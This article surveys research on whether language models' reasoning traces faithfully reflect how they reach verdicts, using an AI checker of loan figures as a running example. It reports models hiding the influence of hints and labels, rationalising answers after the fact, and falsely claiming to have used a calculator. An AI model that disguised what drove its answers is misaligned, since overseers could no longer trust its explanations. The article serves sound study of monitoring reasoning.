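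Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference to how often they mentioned hints. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100% in the main experiment. But when Mehta gave the same instruction with questions that contained no hint, 68.2% of the replies still counted as reporting one. The scoring program searched for words such as "hint" and "metadata", so it may have counted replies such as "I found no hints" as reports.

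The instruction may also have done harm: in a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% when it was added, and the share of hinted answers rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Mehta did not match the questions between conditions, so differences in difficulty may explain part of these changes. Even so, asking a checker to report what influenced it is a poor substitute for removing the suspected influence and rerunning the checker.

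### Cutting short or altering the reasoning

A hint test can reveal that a trace omits a reason, but it doesn't show whether the reasons in the trace affect the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by altering the traces of a 175-billion-parameter model. The model wrote a trace for each multiple-choice question. The researchers then cut the trace off after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what remained. If the model gave the same answer with no trace as with the full trace, the reasoning had not changed its answer.

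The researchers also planted mistakes in the model's reasoning. In one question, 30% of a population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. The researchers replaced the sentence containing the 24% with one containing 20%. Continuing from there, the model calculated 6% and chose a different option, so its answer depended on the altered step.

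The trace changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Replacing the traces with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over having no trace, and rewording the traces left accuracy about the same. The benefit therefore seems to have come from the content of the traces, not from extra computing time or information hidden in the choice of words.

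One explanation for the variation is that the answer depends on the trace when the model can't solve the problem without it. The model got 28% of the algebra problems right without a trace and 43% with one, but it got 96% of the easiest science questions right either way. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models relied less on their traces on most tasks, which would fit this explanation if larger models can more often answer without a trace.

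This is encouraging for some numerical checks. A checker that has to add forty line items without a code tool probably needs its written steps, so its verdict is more likely to depend on them. It can judge whether a 2% default probability "looks reasonable" without writing any steps, so its stated reasons for that judgment deserve more suspicion. But need only partly explains how much the verdict depends on the steps. On a set of logic questions, written steps raised accuracy by just one percentage point but changed the answer more often than on any other task except algebra.

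A model's stated reasons can be accurate even when its answer doesn't depend on the trace. A person who sees at once that a total is wrong may likewise explain afterwards exactly how they could tell. Lanham and colleagues write that reasoning produced after the conclusion can be faithful, and that reasoning produced before it can be unfaithful. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) supports separating whether an answer depends on the trace from whether the trace is faithful. Models with strong prior beliefs about a question mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace, but unfaithful traces were more common when those beliefs were weak.

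### Flawed arguments and silent corrections

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) planted whole arguments instead of single mistakes. OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a particular wrong answer to each of 7,186 problems in seven areas, including mathematics, code, tables and law. The researchers inserted this argument at the start of a model's trace, so that the model continued from the argument as if it were its own. They compared the result with an ordinary run, using only cases where the planted argument disagreed with the model's usual reasoning.

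Han and colleagues call the reasoning faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, consistency, requires the trace, the explanation and the answer to reach the same conclusion, unless the text identifies the error in the earlier reasoning. The second, causal influence, requires the planted argument to change the conclusion of either the later reasoning or the answer.

Suppose someone starts the bakery checker's trace with the false claim that the firm has repaid most of its £480,000 debt and that the £48,000 figure is therefore right. If the rest of the trace relies on the claim and the checker returns "valid", its reasoning is faithful but its verdict is wrong. If the checker returns the correct verdict, "error", but nothing in the trace corrects the claim, the verdict contradicts the reasoning. Han and colleagues call this second case a silent correction.

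Across 12 open models, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful by this definition. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B. By subject, the share was lowest in code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%), and higher in tables (57.9%) and law (70.2%). Han and colleagues suggest that silent corrections are more likely in code and mathematics because a model has to repair a wrong step to reach a usable answer, whereas legal questions can support several defensible arguments. Most numerical checks are more like the mathematics tasks than the legal ones.

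However, a checker can get a low score even when it does what a user would hope for. Suppose it writes, "The file shows no repayment, so this claim is wrong", and returns "error" as usual. This response meets the consistency condition, but on a strict reading it fails the condition of causal influence, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Most of the failures in the study were inconsistencies, so this objection affects only a minority of them.

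Training also seems to affect faithfulness. In two model families trained on worked examples, adding reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers lowered the faithful share, from about 60% to 46% in one and from 61% to 51% in the other. Han and colleagues think current rewards favour a correct answer in the right format, whether or not the trace supports it.

Han and colleagues also tested whether more accurate models have more faithful reasoning. After adjusting for differences between models and between tasks, they found a correlation of only 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), which is compatible with no link or a modest one. The study's design partly explains the low correlation, since a model that faithfully follows a planted argument ends up with a wrong answer. Even so, a checker's good record on test items is at best weak evidence that its stated reasons produced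 its verdicts.

The link may be stronger for single answers. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 traces from four models as faithful or unfaithful.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful trace | 605 | 189 | 76% |
| Unfaithful trace | 185 | 204 | 48% |

Shen and colleagues emphasise how often faithfulness and correctness diverge, but their counts also show that answers with faithful traces were right much more often than those with unfaithful ones. Some of this difference may come from the mix of subjects, because a hard subject can produce both more wrong answers and more unfaithful traces. The experts also had to judge faithfulness from signs in the text, such as skipped steps, because nobody could observe the models' actual reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against this kind of judgement because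 it may measure how sound the reasoning looks rather than how faithful it is.

### Contradictory answers without a planted hint

Planted hints and arguments are artificial, and a model might behave differently on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) therefore asked models to compare two things and then reversed the question. "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?" can't both have the answer "yes". If a model argues for "yes" both times, something other than the facts may be influencing its answers.

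The researchers built 7,400 pairs of such questions about, for example, the areas of counties, the lengths of books and the release dates of films. Each model answered every question ten times. A pair counted as unfaithful only if the share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions. The model also had to favour "yes" or "no" across the whole group of similar questions, and its wrong answers had to match that preference. These criteria exclude most chance contradictions.

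Between about 3% and 20% of the pairs met these conditions, including 19.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 16.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning had to compare the release dates of two films. It answered "yes" in 25 of 25 runs with the films in one order and in 23 of 25 with the order reversed. It could not reliably give the release date of one of the films, and it gave different dates for that film to support each answer.

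In other traces, models kept the facts the same but changed the standard of comparison. A model might use the area within a city's official limits to argue that the city was smaller, and a broader measure of its area to argue that it was larger. Each argument looks reasonable by itself, so a user who asked only one of the questions would have no reason to doubt it.

Longer reasoning did not reliably make the model more faithful. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit rose from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens, the share of unfaithful pairs rose from 3.2% to about 7.4%. The model more often replied that it lacked the information when it had the lower limit, and sometimes invented reasons for a definite answer when it had the higher one.

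Arcuschin and colleagues interpret most of these contradictions as rationalisation, in which the model settles on an answer and then generates reasons for it. They also consider that the wording of the question may change which facts the model recalls, and that the answer may then follow from those facts, in which case the trace would accurately describe an unreliable process. They do not claim to have settled the matter, but they prefer the first explanation because the errors favour one answer across whole groups of questions, and because measurements inside the network partly predict that bias before the reasoning starts.

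A user can test a checker the same way by asking in separate runs whether the bakery's 2% is too low and whether it is too high. If the checker argues for "yes" both times, the user can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing the right figure. Consistent answers are less informative, because a checker that misread the debt would deny every time that the 2% is too low.

### The signal as a hint

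Every prompt that asks for a check contains the signal itself, which resembles a hint. The hint tests suggest that a displayed 2% could move the model's verdict towards "valid" without the model giving it as a cause in its stated reasons. Neither Young nor Mehta tested this, because their hints were suggested answers to multiple-choice questions, not numbers that the model had to check.

Separate evidence supports the first part of the inference, that a displayed number can change the answer. In the experiment by Carletti and colleagues, several small models followed a wrong forecast instead of the data. But those models could not write reasons before answering, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have mentioned the forecast. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), which is about producing reasoning traces for training,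 similarly warns that showing a model the target answer anchors its reasoning to that answer and makes the reasoning worse.

Two studies of language models as judges come closer to testing both parts. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had models compare pairs of texts with made-up date or author labels, then swapped the labels without changing the texts. The judges favoured texts labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled 1950, and texts labelled as human-written over those labelled as model-written. On one dataset, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4%. The judges' written justifications never mentioned the labels.

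*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) extended the method to more models and types of label, and found that labels influenced all the models. Open-weight models occasionally mentioned the label in their justifications. Closed models such as Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini did so less often but were no less biased. By analogy, a note that a score comes from "the bank's validated risk model" might make a checker more likely to approve it. But both studies concern preferences between texts, so they do not directly show how a checker judges a number.

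A signal is also not fully analogous to a hint, because the question is about the signal and a checker's reasons almost always mention it. For example, "The 2% is consistent with the firm's steady profits" mentions the number but doesn't disclose that seeing it affected the judgement. Searching for mentions, as the hint tests do, therefore wouldn't show whether the checker had disclosed the signal's effect.

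The planted hints were also always wrong, whereas most signals are right. Relying on a program that is usually right can be sensible, but then the verdict adds no independent evidence about the number. Models may also disclose helpful hints less often than harmful ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. If this also holds for checkers, their reliance on a signal would be hardest to detect when the signal is right.

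In a direct test, a researcher would use loan files with known answers and ask the checker for its own estimate of the default probability. In separate runs, the prompt would show the program's correct number, a wrong number or no number. Suppose the checker's estimates for the bakery average 10% when it sees no number and 4% when it sees the 2%. Showing the number has lowered the average estimate by six percentage points, and the researcher can check whether any of the checker's explanations give the number as a reason for the lower estimate.

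### Explanations as predictors of correctness

An explanation that doesn't describe how the model reached its verdict may still help to predict whether the verdict is right. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 30,300 labels that four language models gave to teachers' remarks in classroom transcripts. For each remark, the models identified what the teacher was doing, such as repeating a pupil's words or asking for a reason, and added a short explanation. Trained educators had already labelled the same remarks.

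The researchers then trained simple statistical classifiers to predict whether a label was correct using only the words of its explanation. The best one was right for 81% of the labels it had not seen in training. The published figures imply that always guessing the more common outcome would have been right for about 54%, so the explanations contained useful information. Explanations of wrong labels contained more hedging words such as "might" and were usually longer. Explanations of correct labels contained more words such as "because", but the difference was small (0.18 per 100 words compared with 0.12).

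Ahtisham and colleagues say they do not assume the explanations are faithful. The explanations can be useful without being faithful, like the highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system.

The predictive power may not come entirely from the quality of the explanation. The words also reveal which label the model chose, and some labels were probably right more often than others, so a classifier could use the label without detecting anything wrong with the reasoning. When the researchers trained a separate classifier for each label, F1 scores (which combine precision and recall and have a maximum of 1) ranged from 0.86 for requests for accuracy to 0.46 for remarks that ask pupils to respond to one another's ideas.

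The method also worked less well for some models, with the best classifier scoring above 0.85 on explanations from GPT-5 and o3 but only 0.75 on those from Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that wrong explanations become harder to recognise as models write more fluently. A lender using this method would need a large set of past verdicts with known answers, and would have to repeat the exercise after changing models. A reader without such data can't safely conclude that an explanation is right just because it uses "therefore" and avoids "might".

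### Changing the factor the checker called decisive

The hint tests require someone to guess in advance what might secretly influence a verdict. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose starting from the explanation instead. A tester writes a second version of the prompt that changes the factors described as decisive in the model's reasoning trace, then runs the model again. The trace counts as faithful if the model's answers to both versions match what the trace implies. They treat this as a form of self-consistency, meaning agreement between a model's description of its behaviour and what it does on related inputs.

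Suppose the checker approves the 2% "because the debts are only £48,000". The tester changes the debts to £480,000 wherever they appear in the prompt and keeps the 2%. If the debts were decisive, the verdict should change to "error". If the checker still returns "valid", now citing the firm's steady profits, the original reason was not decisive. Verdicts vary between runs, so the tester should repeat both versions. A fall from nine approvals in ten runs to one in ten is much stronger evidence than a single changed verdict.

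This test suits numerical checks because the source system's formula shows what the verdict should be after the change. It also works with commercial models that don't let users edit their traces, a restriction that led Han and colleagues to concentrate on open models. The tester has to change the facts consistently. If one sentence still mentions £48,000, the checker may return "error" because the prompt contradicts itself.

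A checker can pass this test even if its explanation leaves out something important. If its verdict depends on both the debts and the loan officer's remark, changing the debts could change the verdict as predicted without revealing the remark's influence. Testers therefore also need to change things the explanation did not mention and check that the verdict stays the same. They can't try every possibility, but they can start with the opinions, labels and earlier verdicts that changed answers in the hint tests.

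Pres and colleagues also suggest using the comparison to train models, by rewarding explanations that correctly predict how the model behaves when the prompt changes. They warn that a model could score well on consistency without being helpful, for example by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. A checker that called every number "uncertain" for lack of information would be consistent but would never catch an error. They therefore recommend also rewarding useful answers during such training.

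## What the network computes and what it says it computed

In the tests described so far, researchers change the prompt or the trace and record the effect on the verdict. With access to the model itself, they can also examine what its network computes on the way to an answer. Addition suits this work because every sum has one right answer and researchers can compare the model's own account of its method with the textbook method.

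### How one model adds 36 and 59

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer in one word. They looked for patterns of activity in the network that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and estimated how each pattern influences later ones.

To add 36 and 59, the network works out the rough size and the last digit of the answer in parallel. For the size, a pattern for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a pattern for a sum near 92. For the last digit, a pattern for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a pattern for a sum ending in 5, much as a person remembers that 6 and 9 make 15. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the network answers 95.

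When the researchers asked how it had got 95, Claude said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method taught in schools. The patterns behind the 95 in this conversation were the same as before, so the model had not switched methods. Its explanation probably differs from its computation because it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, while its way of adding developed separately as training adjusted the network to produce right answers.

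The researchers also tested whether the last-digit pattern affects the model's output. The same pattern is active when the model completes a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, because the publication year is 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, plus 36. When they replaced this pattern with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

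This is one sum in one model, and the method captures only part of the computation. The example shows that a model can give a right answer and a false account of how it got there, but not how often this happens.

### Other accounts of addition

Other models split the computation in a similar way. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) reports that some internal patterns change slowly as numbers grow and approximate the size of the answer. Others repeat at short intervals and give remainders, such as whether the answer is odd or even. Models that learned addition from scratch used only the slow patterns and were less accurate.

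*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) tests three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The best, Llama 3.1 8B, got 98% right. The paper also describes repeating patterns, but the models seem to represent three-digit numbers differently, so the findings may not extend to the figures in a balance sheet.

Researchers agree less on what each part of the network does. Each layer of a language model has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP module, which processes the information at each token. Zhou and colleagues attribute the computation of the remainders mainly to attention. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that in models that are good at arithmetic, attention passes information on and the MLP modules combine it, but that weak models lack this division.

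Longer sums make carrying harder, because a model writes the first digit of a total before the later digits that determine the carry. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers in 10,000 problems. They propose that the network estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, for each column. If $r_{p+j}$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right of column $p$, the potential is

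$$\Phi_p = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_{p+j}}{10^j}$$

and the carry is its whole-number part. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11. The potential at the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry is 1 and the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6.

The network's estimate is slightly noisy. A small error at 1.51 doesn't change the carry, but a small upward error at 1.98 turns a carry of 1 into a carry of 2 and makes the digit one too high. The model's errors were most common near these thresholds, where the carry changes. A checker that adds a long column of figures without a code tool may therefore get a total that is wrong by one in a single digit, which is hard to notice even when that digit is in the millions.

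### What a reading of an internal state can show

Researchers often read a network's internal state with a probe, a small statistical model trained to predict a known quantity, such as a carry, from the network's activity. Wen and colleagues could often use probes to recover the right digit when the language model had written a wrong one. They also built a check that compares two quantities decoded by probes, and report that it corrected many of the errors while the language model was writing.

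A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, the bakery's loan file contains the right debt whether or not the lender's program uses that figure. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to change the internal state and see the answer change as they predicted, as with the citation that moved from 1995 to 1998.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) attempted this for carries in Olmo-3-7B, an open model with published versions from three successive training stages. Probes predicted the carries about equally well in the first and final versions. Dalton then took pairs of sums that differed in one carry and swapped part of the network's internal state between them. If that part held the carry the network was using, only one digit of the answer should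 have changed.

A method that learns which part to swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 pairs for the first version and 12.5% for the final one. A simpler swap at a fixed place never did. These failures don't prove that the network ignores the carry, because the information may be spread more widely or Dalton may have changed the wrong part.

### When the written steps do the work

Claude answered 36 + 59 without writing any steps, so its explanation came afterwards. A model that writes out a longer calculation may depend on what it writes. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) tested models on controlled multi-step arithmetic problems in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*. They found that the models had not derived the answer by the end of the question and computed the intermediate results as they wrote them down. Kudo and colleagues conclude that the written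 steps reflect the internal computation. This fits Lanham and colleagues' earlier finding that answers to algebra problems often changed without the written steps.

Dalton tested individual lines by blocking the model from using them while it wrote the rest. Blocking a line that applied a carry, such as "2 + 4 + 1", disrupted the relevant digit about as often as blocking a random line. The model could probably recover the carry from the previous line, where it had worked it out. When Dalton blocked both lines, the final version of Olmo made more errors in that digit than when he blocked two random lines. Errors in other digits also increased, so the loss of the carry may not explain the whole effect. Still, this is another example of how testing one line at a time can miss a step that matters.

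A model can also work backwards from a suggested answer when it writes out its steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku was given a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. In response to one prompt, it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation in the network. In another prompt, the user said they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the network divided 4 by 5 and gave a cosine of about 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the steps changed to match it. In an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model did the calculation and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

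Someone can catch the invented cosine without access to the network. A calculator gives about 0.755 with the angle in radians, so the step is wrong regardless of how the model arrived at it.

### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Steps can be correct and still have no influence on the answer. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its trace: probing the network's activity, cutting the trace short and forcing the model to answer, and giving the text so far to a separate language model, which predicts the answer or replies that it cannot yet tell. If the first two methods predict the answer much earlier than the third, the model continues to write as if the question were open when its answer is already largely settled. The paper calls this performative reasoning.

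They found a lot of it on a broad set of exam questions that mostly require recall. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 had to say what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe gave the model's eventual answer a probability above 90% before the trace began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In 215 of 522 traces on such questions, the probability stayed at 90% or more throughout.

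For DeepSeek-R1, all three predictions started near chance on graduate-level science questions and improved at similar rates, which suggests that the model needed its reasoning to reach an answer. The contrast with easier questions was weaker for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Numerical checks that require a calculation are probably more like the harder questions, while quick judgements of plausibility are probably more like the easier ones.

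A long trace is therefore weak evidence of a thorough check. A checker could write "let me compare the debts again" three times after it was already almost certain to answer "valid". Such phrases are still somewhat informative, because expressions of doubt and changes of direction were about half as common, per step, in the 215 traces where the answer never seemed to be in question.

An early answer can be a good one. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% kept 97% of its accuracy on the easier questions and saved 68% of the tokens. But an answer that looks settled can still change. On a question about Python 3, the probe had reached 90% for the answer that would be right in Python 2. The difference between the versions then came up in the trace, and the answer changed. All the questions were multiple-choice, so it is uncertain how early a checker settles on a verdict about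 a whole spreadsheet.

### Which steps matter

A user who can't probe the network might try to pick out the decisive steps by reading the trace. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how well other language models can do this. They define the importance of a step as the change it makes to the chance that the model reaches its original final answer. If $V(s)$ is that chance when the model continues from the text so far, $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after it adds step $a$, the importance is

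$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The researchers estimated these chances by letting the model continue 50 times from each point in a trace and counting how often it reached the same answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice considered that it might have made a mistake. The first remark, about the problem's setup, made no difference. The second, about the coordinates of one point, led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. It is hard to tell from the text alone which remark mattered.

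Steps like the second are rare. In traces on mathematics problems by Qwen3-1.7B, only about 2% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Without special training, large enough language models judged the steps better than random guessing would, but even the best fell far short of the accuracy the data allowed. Training on examples helped mainly when the final answer was wrong. Among the 0.5% of steps the trained models ranked highest, 55% to 60% mattered in traces with wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in traces with right ones.

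These judges were language models, so the study doesn't show whether an accountant would do better with a checker's trace. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure can miss a necessary step. If a model always compares the two debt figures at some point, writing the comparison down doesn't change how likely the verdict is, so the step scores zero even though the verdict requires it.

By the same method, 58% of a small model's traces on moral questions contained at least one step that mattered to the answer. When the prompt hinted at an answer, the share fell to 15%, because the hint had usually determined the answer before the reasoning began.

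### Detecting unfaithful reasoning from inside

If the text is a poor guide to what the network computed, the network's activity might be a better one. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called VERITAS, which translates the network's state at each layer into the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The researchers compared reasoning traces labelled faithful or unfaithful and selected the words that best separated the two groups, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new trace, VERITAS measures how strongly the internal states match these words, and how the match changes across layers and from the start of the trace to the end. A simple classifier then uses these measurements to label the trace faithful or unfaithful.

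For Qwen3-4B, the table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful traces and the share of unfaithful traces that a method labels correctly. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Traces | Language model judging the text | Simple probe of the last token | VERITAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed a misleading hint | 0.581 | 0.819 | 0.852 |
| Algebra problems | 0.673 | 0.730 | 0.765 |
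| Logic problems | 0.606 | 0.561 | 0.719 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.571 | 0.559 | 0.768 |
| Biomedical questions | 0.444 | 0.517 | 0.641 |

VERITAS averaged 0.749 with this model and 0.737 with Llama 3.1 8B. These scores are clearly better than those of the other methods, but too low to rely on for a single verdict. For example, if 200 of a checker's 1,000 traces are unfaithful and the detector labels 75% of each kind correctly, it flags 150 unfaithful traces and 200 faithful ones, so most of its flags are wrong.

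It is also unclear what the detector measures. Other models wrote most of the traces, and Qwen and Llama only processed the finished text. VERITAS therefore usually has no access to the computation that produced the trace, and may be responding to properties of the writing that a second model picks up. The experts in the study by Shen and colleagues, who labelled four of the five sets, also had only the text. A detector that works on a second model would be convenient for a commercial checker whose internal states users can't access, but it couldn't establish what happened inside the checker.

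### Reports that depend on the internal state

Claude's account of its addition was false, but models may still be able to report on their own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) requires such a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes. A model may correctly call itself a language model only because it learned the phrase in training. To test for causal dependence, the researchers inserted the pattern for a concept into the network and checked whether the model's reports reflected it. The reports were accurate only some of the time. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a controlled task in which a model had to report whether and where researchers had altered its internal state, and identifies parts of the network that influence these reports.

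These results count against Sarkar's claim that self-explanations have no grounded link to the process, but the link can be weak. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which models reported how much weight they had given each attribute when making choices. The reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that had actually driven the choices, so they accounted for less than a third of the variation in those weights. They also described stable tendencies, whereas a user who asks why a checker approved the bakery's 2% wants to know about one verdict.

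### A true account or a checkable derivation

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people and language models both explain themselves in terms of the subject matter, and that neither has transparent access to the mechanism behind the answer. A person explaining a sum, for example, describes the arithmetic and not their neurons. The argument is an analogy and not an experimental result, but it raises the question of what a checker's explanation is for.

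Claude's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 doesn't describe what the network did, but it does show that 95 is correct. Anyone can check that 6 and 9 make 15, and that 3, 5 and the carried 1 make 9, without knowing how Claude works. An accurate description of the network would be less useful for checking the answer. One set of patterns gave "near 92" and another gave "ends in 5", which confirms 95 only if both worked properly.

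In the bakery example too, if the checker returns "error" and cites the two debt figures and the default probability each one gives, the user can open the file and run the formula to check them, however the checker reached its verdict.

Running code also helps the checker find errors. When it does so, the software should save the code, the inputs and the output so that the user or another program can repeat the calculation and confirm that the verdict agrees with the result. A model's statement that it ran a calculation is not enough, as Claude's imaginary calculator shows.

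A derivation supports "error" better than it supports "valid". One confirmed mistake shows that a number is wrong, but an approval covers only what the checker examined. A checker could recompute the formula from £48,000, get 2%, and return "valid". Every line of its derivation would be true even if it had never opened the loan file. The user has to compare the derivation with a list of what needed checking, such as the inputs, units, dates and formula.

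Some verdicts have no full derivation. If a checker judges that a company's sales can't plausibly grow by 40% a year, the user can verify the growth rates it cites but not how much weight it gave them. For such verdicts, it matters more what influenced the judgement, and tests that change the prompt are more useful than a polished explanation.

An account of the process can also predict where a checker will fail next, which a derivation of one total cannot do. For example, the carry potential predicts errors in sums where a carry is close to a threshold, so a tester can write more of those sums. A lender choosing a checker for the next thousand loan files needs that kind of prediction or, more practically, the checker's recall and false alarm rate on files with known errors.

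## What variation between repeated runs measures

A lender can measure a checker's recall and false alarm rate only on files with known errors, which take work to prepare. Rerunning the checker on the same file is quick and doesn't require knowing the right answer. Ten runs that all return "valid" will probably reassure the lender more than one would. Whether they should depends on why runs differ and whether they differ more when the verdict is wrong.

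### Measures for verdicts, numbers and text

Suppose 7 of 10 runs approve the bakery's 2% default probability and 3 return "error". The agreement rate, which is the share of runs that return the most common verdict, is 0.7. Entropy measures how evenly the runs spread over the possible verdicts. If $p_i$ is the share of runs that return verdict $i$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

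For the bakery, this gives 0.36 + 0.52 = 0.88 bits. Entropy is 0 when all runs agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two verdicts. It is most useful when there are more than two verdicts. If the checker can also answer "uncertain", splits of 6–4–0 and 6–2–2 both have an agreement rate of 0.6, but their entropies are 0.97 and 1.37 bits.

*Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) instead uses the average agreement between pairs of runs. Ten runs form 45 pairs, and in the bakery's case 24 of those pairs, or 53%, agree. The same ten runs are 70% consistent by one measure and 53% by the other, so figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies use the same measure.

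The usual measure for numbers is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. If a checker estimates the bakery's default probability as 7%, 9%, 11%, 13% and 15% in five runs, the mean is 11% and the variance is (16 + 4 + 0 + 4 + 16) / 5 = 8. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is 2.8 percentage points.

Free text is harder to measure because two explanations can differ in every word and mean the same thing. Suppose five runs produce these explanations:

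- The debt should be £480,000.
- Someone dropped a zero from the debt.
- The program's debt is a tenth of the real figure.
- The interest rate is out of date.
- There is no error.

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, groups the texts by meaning and then computes the entropy of the groups. The three explanations about the debt form one group, so the entropy is 1.37 bits. Counting every wording separately would give 2.32 bits, and grouping only by verdict would give 0.72. The result depends on how fine the groups are. A language model can do the grouping by judging whether each of two texts implies the other, but it can make mistakes.

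### How much ten runs can establish

The share of "valid" verdicts in ten runs is an estimate of how often the checker would return "valid" if the lender kept running it. With $n$ runs and an observed share $p$, the standard error of the estimate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{10}} \approx 0.14$$

If a checker approves a number in seven of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its approval rate runs from about 0.40 to 0.89, so the result doesn't establish that it approves the number more often than not. A checker that returned each verdict half the time would produce a split of 7 to 3 or wider, in either direction, in about a third of sets of ten runs.

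The agreement rate is also inflated when there are few runs, because it is the share of runs that gave the most common verdict. With five runs and two possible verdicts, it can't be lower than 60%, and a checker that chose at random would average 69%.

Unanimous runs don't show that a checker would always give the same answer. A checker that returns "error" in 26% of its runs has about a 5% chance of approving the number ten times in a row. One that returns "error" in 45% of its runs has about the same chance of approving it five times in a row. Reducing the standard error for the bakery to 0.05 would take about 84 runs.

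A lender who wants to know how stable a checker is in general can spread the runs over many files. Five runs on each of 200 files give a poor estimate of stability on any single file but a good estimate of average stability. More runs improve only the estimate of the checker's behaviour. After a thousand runs on one file, the lender would have a precise estimate of how often the checker approves the 2% figure, but would still not know whether the figure is correct.

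### Sources of variation

Hydari and Iqbal classify variation by where it enters the system. Random token sampling is only one source, and each source requires its own test.

| Source | What changes between runs | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The software draws different tokens from the same probabilities | Repeat the same prompt with the same model in fresh sessions |
| Serving | Rounding changes the probabilities slightly | Set the temperature to zero and repeat at busy and quiet times |
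| Prompt wording | The model receives different text | Write several equivalent prompts and repeat each one |
| Model updates | The provider changes the model behind the same name | Keep a fixed set of files and recheck them regularly |
| Live data | Searches or databases return different material | Save the material and reuse it |

The software around the model can also change the result. Hydari and Iqbal include in this software time limits, automatic retries and the rules that turn the model's text into an action. A program that searches the reply for the word "valid" may count "not valid" as an approval.

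Repeating one prompt doesn't show how much its wording affects the answer. Suppose a lender asks "Is this default probability right?" and gets "valid" in 9 of 10 runs, then asks "Is anything wrong with this default probability?" and gets "valid" in only 2 of 10. The checker is fairly consistent with either prompt alone, but across both prompts, 11 of 20 runs return "valid", which looks close to random. If "valid" counts as 1 and "error" as 0, the total variance is 0.2475. Differences between runs of the same prompt account for 0.125 of this. The difference between the two prompts accounts for the other 0.1225, about half the total, which a lender who used only one prompt would have missed.

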